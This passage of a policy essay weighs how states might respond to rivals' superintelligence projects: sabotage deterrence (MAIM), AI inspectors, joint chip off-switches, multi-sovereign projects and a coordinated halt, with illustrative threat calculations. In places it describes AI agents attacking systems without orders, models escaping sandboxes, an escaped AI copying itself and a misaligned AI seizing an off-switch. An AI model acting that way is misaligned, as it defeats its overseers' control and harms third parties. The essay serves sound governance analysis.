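American leaders talk about AI mainly as a source of power. Donald Trump's remark "Whoever wins AI wins," which Kluth quotes, makes sense only if the winner controls what it builds. A Chinese official could easily read the remark as a statement of what Washington would do with a large lead, although it is a slogan about American ambitions and does not threaten Chinese projects.

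In September 2026, China's internet regulator warned about losing control of advanced models that escape from sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test them. The same month, the minister of state security wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. He might have meant that American hackers would use AI against China, or that AI agents would attack Chinese systems without orders, as OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. Proof that American systems obeyed their owners would ease the fear of agents acting without orders, but not the fear of hackers.

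When the US and Chinese governments have acted together on AI, they have concentrated on accidents. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and Washington announced a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel is most useful for events neither side intended, and can do less about the fear that one side will deliberately use a superintelligence against the other.

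Governments may find accidents easier to discuss. A state considering sabotage against a rival has good reasons to keep quiet. Lyndon Johnson made no public comments about China's nuclear programme before its test, while his officials studied air raids and commando attacks. Foster's recollections of Kennedy stayed secret until 1994, and the State Department's main study of the attack options was still classified in 2000. If a government had already tampered with a rival's training run, the public might not learn of it for decades.

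Open attacks on data centres would be easier to see but hard to interpret. Data centres also serve banks, governments and armies, so a state at war has ordinary military reasons to hit them. Such a strike would support MAIM only if the attacker was trying to stop the AI being developed there, and its stated reason might not be the real one. MIRI asks why nobody has yet seen such sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that no state has started a full recursion, so no rival has had the reason to attack that they describe. This answer is reasonable, but it means that their main prediction has not yet been tested.

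### Where the nuclear comparison stops

In 1964 American officials knew what an atomic bomb could do, so they only had to judge what China would do with one. A government watching a rival's AI project would have to judge both what the finished system could do and what its owner would order it to do. Uncertainty about the system's abilities might lead the government to hold back until it was too late, or to assume the worst.

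A closer parallel is the period from 1945 to 1949, when the Soviet Union faced a hostile United States that controlled the world's only atomic bombs. It did not attack the American programme but stole the design and built its own bomb, which fits Khoja's suggestion that stealing a rival's model weights is a way to close a dangerous gap. But the Soviet Union had no practical way to destroy factories in Tennessee and Washington State, so its restraint is weak evidence of what it would have done with the means that Hendrycks and Khoja think states have now.

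In the 1980s Soviet leaders feared that the Strategic Defense Initiative would let the United States strike first without fear of retaliation. They responded mainly with diplomacy, and Mikhail Gorbachev pressed Ronald Reagan to limit the programme at Reykjavik in 1986. This was the kind of threat MAIM describes, a controlled system that might cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, and it did not lead to war. But the programme was years from producing a working shield, and many experts doubted it ever would, so Moscow had time to negotiate. It is much harder to know what Moscow would have done if it had believed that the shield would be ready in six months and that hackers could stop it.

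## What could reduce the threat besides alignment

A government that fears a rival's controlled superintelligence needs a remedy that limits the rival's power or gives others a share of it. Similarly, when Mikhail Gorbachev worried about the Strategic Defense Initiative, he asked Ronald Reagan to limit the programme. Proof that American officers had firm control of their interceptors would not have reassured him.

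The earlier model of a government weighing sabotage illustrates how much such a remedy could help. In that model, one frightened rival rated the harm from domination at 90 and the harm from a loss of control at 100. It attacked if its expected loss from leaving the project alone, multiplied by a 0.8 chance of successful sabotage, exceeded 20. The table gives this product for four combinations of the two dangers, again with invented numbers.

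| Chance of losing control | Control brings dominance 80% of the time | Control brings dominance 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 64.3 | 34.1 |
| 5% | 58.7 | 17.7 |

Better alignment alone lowers the figure from 64.3 to 58.7. Limiting dominance alone lowers it to 34.1, and even if dominance were impossible it would still be 24. Combining better alignment with limits on dominance lowers it to 17.7, the only one of these results low enough to end the threat. A proposal that does only one of the two may therefore need to be combined with another.

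### Projects that rivals can reach

MAIM's simplest proposal is that states leave their AI projects open to sabotage by rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues would secure this arrangement with formal understandings. It lowers the chance that one state becomes dominant, since rivals can wreck a project before its lead grows, but it does not make the AI easier to control.

Deterrence might buy time for alignment research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow AI development without stopping it. But they also discuss the worry that states in a long standoff might want AIs that can prevail over a hostile power, and that training for this could encourage the power-seeking that makes an AI dangerous to everyone. They leave open which effect would be larger.

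Exposure also has to be selective. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher point out that security must be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let a rival government watch and sabotage it. Few levels of security meet both conditions, and fewer will if AI makes small groups better at hacking.

A project's exposure to sabotage lets a nervous rival put off an attack only if that exposure lasts, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it will. They expect better algorithms, better chips and training spread across many sites to eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, which would leave a saboteur without an obvious target.

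### An AI that inspects

MAIM's main rule, against unsupervised recursion, does more than exposure because it guards against both a rival's dominance and the loss of control over AI. But a state can enforce the rule only if it can tell when a rival breaks it. From outside, a data centre that serves a chatbot may look much like one where AIs are designing their successors, so a government might attack a chatbot's data centre by mistake.

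Hendrycks and colleagues want states to let one another inspect their AI sites. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. Because human inspectors may remember and repeat what they see, they would rather send in an AI. It would read the code and commands at a site and report only whether the site is making new destabilising models. Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible.

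If an AI inspector reports only a verdict, false alarms are hard to resolve. An AI that inspects 200 data centres a week and wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time would raise about two false alarms a week, and an accused state could not easily clear itself without revealing the secrets that the arrangement protects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a possible fallback, in which an alarm triggers a costlier and more reliable check, such as a visit by human inspectors or a search of the logs.

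AI inspectors can visit only the sites that a state declares or that its rivals find, and checking new models doesn't show how the owner is using an old one. Both sides also have to trust the inspector. Washington would not admit an AI that Beijing had trained alone, because it might be a spy. Making an inspector trustworthy requires some alignment research, but engineers can test a system with one narrow job far more thoroughly than a superintelligence.

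### Joint off-switches

An inspection reduces the danger only if states act on a bad result. Under MAIM, one state can always sabotage another's project, but Hendrycks and colleagues would also like states to install joint off-switches so that they could disable a project by agreed means.

The measures against chip smuggling in *Superintelligence Strategy* suggest how a shared off switch might work. AI chips would need a fresh cryptographic signature at regular intervals and would stop working without one. If the chips in a training centre needed signatures from both Washington and Beijing, either government could halt the work by withholding its own, without a cyberattack or missile strike.

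The harder problem is deciding who may use the switch. If both governments had to agree to a shutdown, the one building the system could refuse, leaving the other unprotected. If either could act alone, each would have a safeguard, but also a way to harass the other during a trade dispute. Governments might accept that risk for a handful of enormous training runs, but they would be much less likely to accept it for the chips that serve hospitals and banks.

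An off-switch lowers both dangers because it can stop a project that is running out of control or one that is giving its owner too large a lead. But it stops only the chips that have it. The owner could move the model's weights to other chips, and an escaped AI might have copied itself elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect their chip controls to be perfect. Barnett and Scher also want the switch protected, since a faction might seize it or a misaligned AI might use it to shut down other AIs.

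### A slow recursion under supervision

These measures only preserve a standoff, which Hendrycks and colleagues do not want to last for decades. Their paper concludes with a scenario in which states grow richer from AI, see more to gain from trade, and relax their rivalry. States could then develop superintelligence through a "slow, multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion" with a low tolerance for risk and negotiated shares of the benefits.

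The recursion would be slow largely because of the supervision. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that people would have to inspect the process closely to keep its safeguards from falling behind, and that this would greatly slow it. Suppose AIs need one week to design each generation and inspectors need three weeks to examine it. The recursion then runs at a quarter of the speed it would have without inspection. If it would have made research ten times faster, it now makes research two and a half times faster, and a four-month lead is worth ten months of progress at the pre-recursion pace instead of forty.

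Supervision therefore narrows the capability gap and gives people a chance to catch a dangerous successor. Alignment alone would not narrow the gap and might widen it, since a developer that trusted its AIs would see little point in stopping for three weeks out of every four. The inspectors also need to come from several countries, because an all-American team could slow an American recursion just as well but would answer to the government that Beijing fears.

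A low tolerance for risk would reduce the other danger, loss of control. Arthur Compton's limit for the first nuclear test was a three-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. If states held a recursion to that standard, the fear of losing control would almost vanish from the model, but a frightened rival would still attack if it expected the controlled system to bring dominance. Nobody knows how to show that a recursion meets such a standard, so following it might mean waiting a very long time to begin.

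A slow official recursion also makes cheating more rewarding. In the example above, a state that secretly ran an unsupervised recursion with the same computing power would move four times as fast as the official project, so even if it started a year late, it would catch up in four months. The supervised recursion therefore depends on inspections and off-switches well beyond the official site.

### Sharing the benefits

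Negotiated benefits give a rival something to lose by attacking. Suppose supervision has cut the chance of losing control to 5% and the chance that control brings dominance to 50%. The frightened rival's figure is 38.2, still well above the threshold of 20 for attacking. If the rival also expected benefits worth 25 from a controlled system, its figure would fall to 19.2 and it would leave the project alone. Alignment alone cannot provide these benefits, because an obedient AI shares the medicines it develops with foreigners only if its owner tells it to.

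The rival also has to believe the offer. If it thinks the owner is only 50% likely to keep its promise, benefits worth 25 count as 12.5, and the figure rises to 28.7. This is the commitment problem again, because a dominant state could stop sharing whenever it liked. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as an open question what recourse others would have if a party with sole control of AI development broke such an agreement.

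Hendrycks and colleagues see the same weakness in their domestic policy. They warn that governments might share the wealth from automation and later withhold it. They propose sharing power too, by giving each citizen a key to a portion of computing power that only that citizen can activate or rent out. States could do something similar, since a country with its own data centre and its own copy of the shared model would not have to rely on anyone else to keep providing access.

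Giving every country a copy is probably the best protection against domination, but it increases the risk that someone loses control of one. If each holder had an independent 2% chance of losing control of its copy, the chance that at least one of five holders would do so is nearly 10%.

### Multi-sovereign deterrence

A more ambitious design, multi-sovereign deterrence, is meant to share power without handing out copies of the AI. An international body would gather most of the world's frontier computing power at a few sites, develop advanced AI there and monitor how member states used it. The design borrows from the European Coal and Steel Community, which from 1952 placed the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours under a common authority, partly to make another war between them impractical.

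If a member broke the rules, the body could cut off that member's access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. Members could also disable the body's own project, since a minority of them, perhaps 30%, could switch off its chips by acting together. As a last resort, states with the means could bomb its sites, which would be far from cities.

Requiring a larger minority makes needless shutdowns less likely, but it also raises the chance that a real danger goes unanswered. Suppose there are five members, and each has a 5% chance in any year of using the switch without good reason. The chance of a needless shutdown is about 23% a year if one member can act alone, and about 2% if it takes two. But suppose three members are allies who would never stop a project that benefits them, and each of the other two would respond to a real danger 80% of the time.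 The chance of a shutdown in response to a real danger is then 96% if either can act alone, but only 64% if both must act.

Multi-sovereign deterrence would lower both dangers if it worked, because no member would have sole command of the system or need to cut corners to stay ahead. Yet equal access to AI would not guarantee equal power, since one state might use the same model to build weapons and automated factories much faster than another. The design would deal with this by monitoring how members used AI and sharing the technology it produced, which would be far more intrusive than inspecting training runs.

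Each site would also be on some member's territory, and that member could seize it. The others could switch off the chips or attack the site, but a member that had stolen the weights might run them elsewhere. A joint project could make such a breakout easier than a standoff would, because the thief would start with the most advanced system in the world. Its partners would have had the same access, which would give them some protection if they could keep running the model after the project collapsed.

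An international body with the only superintelligence might become the dominant power, so the design would restrict its use of advanced AI to a few purposes, mainly making AI safe and building defences. The design would also have to define defences carefully, because rivals would fear a missile shield far more than protection against viruses. Every member might have a vote on the off-switch, but only a few could carry out the threat to bomb the sites, so the smaller members would depend on the larger ones if the switch failed.

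A joint project would put the states left out of it in a worse position. If the United States and China built superintelligence together, Russia would face two dominant powers instead of one. One alarmed rival is enough to lead to sabotage, so a joint project has to either reassure outsiders or admit them.

Admitting other countries raises the question of how to divide shares. A quota based on population would give the United States, with about 4% of the world's people, a small part of a technology in which it leads. A quota based on existing computing power would preserve its lead and might not reassure other countries. A coalition of willing countries would be easier to start, but if it included the United States and excluded China, Beijing could reasonably see it as an American bid for dominance backed by allies.

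### A coordinated halt

States could also avoid these questions for a while by not building superintelligence. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher favour a regime in which governments would first create an Off Switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Governments could then use it to impose a Halt, which would begin with emergency measures if an AI had already escaped, followed by a pause of months or years and then a moratorium that might last decades. Barnett and Scher think the United States might pause alone at first, which would show that it took the danger seriously, and use its lead to negotiate.

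A halt lowers both dangers while it lasts, because nobody has a superintelligence to control or to lose control of. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as low under a halt and medium in a world of sabotage threats, but they rate the risk of a harmful lock-in, such as a permanent authoritarian regime, as medium in both cases. Whoever controlled the world's chips would be very powerful even without superintelligence, so Barnett and Scher suggest studying protocols that would require several parties to act together.

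The US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states are proposed as possible authorities over the switch, and a frightened rival would care a great deal which one controlled it. If the US alone controlled it, Washington would have much of the power that its rivals fear. If the Security Council did, any of the five permanent members could veto a halt to its own project. A coalition in which a minority of members could use the switch looks more reassuring, though it would have the same problem with false alarms as the multi-sovereign design.

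For a halt to work, other states must also be able to stop a violation within the breakout time, which is how long a state would need to complete forbidden work once it began in earnest. Suppose a secret training run takes eight weeks, and the other states need two weeks to detect it, three to agree on a response and one to carry it out. That leaves two weeks to spare. But if better algorithms cut the computing power needed by two-thirds each year, an estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, the same chips could finish the run in under three weeks a year later. A halt might slow that progress, since researchers would have less computing power for experiments. Barnett and Scher still worry that more and more existing hardware would become dangerous, and they mention dismantling the AI chip supply chain as one way to lengthen breakout time.

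The halt that Barnett and Scher prefer would end once people had justified confidence that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. If that confidence covered only alignment, the country that led before the halt might resume its lead, and its rivals would be as frightened as before. The rivals would therefore want to settle who could build superintelligence before agreeing that it was safe to build. Barnett and Scher leave most such questions for later, but they suggest that a single international project, like the physics laboratory CERN, might build it cautiously. The halt could thus lead back to a joint project, with all the difficulties of sharing control.

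A halt, like a joint project, would need states to reach an agreement and keep to it. Barnett and Scher want one that can survive changes of government better than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States abandoned three years later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that enforcement with agreed limits is unlikely to increase the chance of military escalation, an advantage over threats of sabotage. But if a state could gain dominance by cheating, the penalties would have to be very strong and might have to apply to quite small violations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for such enforcement beyond severe economic sanctions, which a state on the verge of dominance might ignore.

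Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards such agreements. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could also complement cooperation by providing more time, which cooperation could put to better use. But they add that deterrence could create enough hostility to ruin most cooperation.

### Where alignment becomes useful again

Any joint project would need a system that obeyed the agreed rules and refused an order from an American general or a Chinese minister unless it came through the common procedure. Otherwise, the member whose engineers had the best access could turn the system against the others despite the voting rules.

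Rivals could more easily trust alignment built in a joint project than a refusal built into one country's own AI, which the owner might fake or remove. Every member of such a project wants the refusal to hold against all the others. Chinese and American engineers could both examine the training from the start, and each group would look hard for a hidden loyalty to the other's government. They might still miss a flaw neither had thought to look for, and they would have to make sure nobody had taken a copy of the AI home.

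They would also have to decide what the system should obey. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that rivals could cooperate on minimal shared standards for what AIs are aligned to, or for the process of aligning them. Agreeing on a process may be easier. Washington and Beijing would probably never agree on what an AI should do about Taiwan, but they might agree that it should take no military action there unless both governments approved.

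Alignment would also help prevent accidents, and in a joint project that could decide whether a rival attacks. If the rival puts the chance of dominance at 80%, cutting the chance of losing control from 30% to 5% barely changes its calculation. Once a joint project has lowered the chance of dominance to 20%, the same safety improvement ends the threat.
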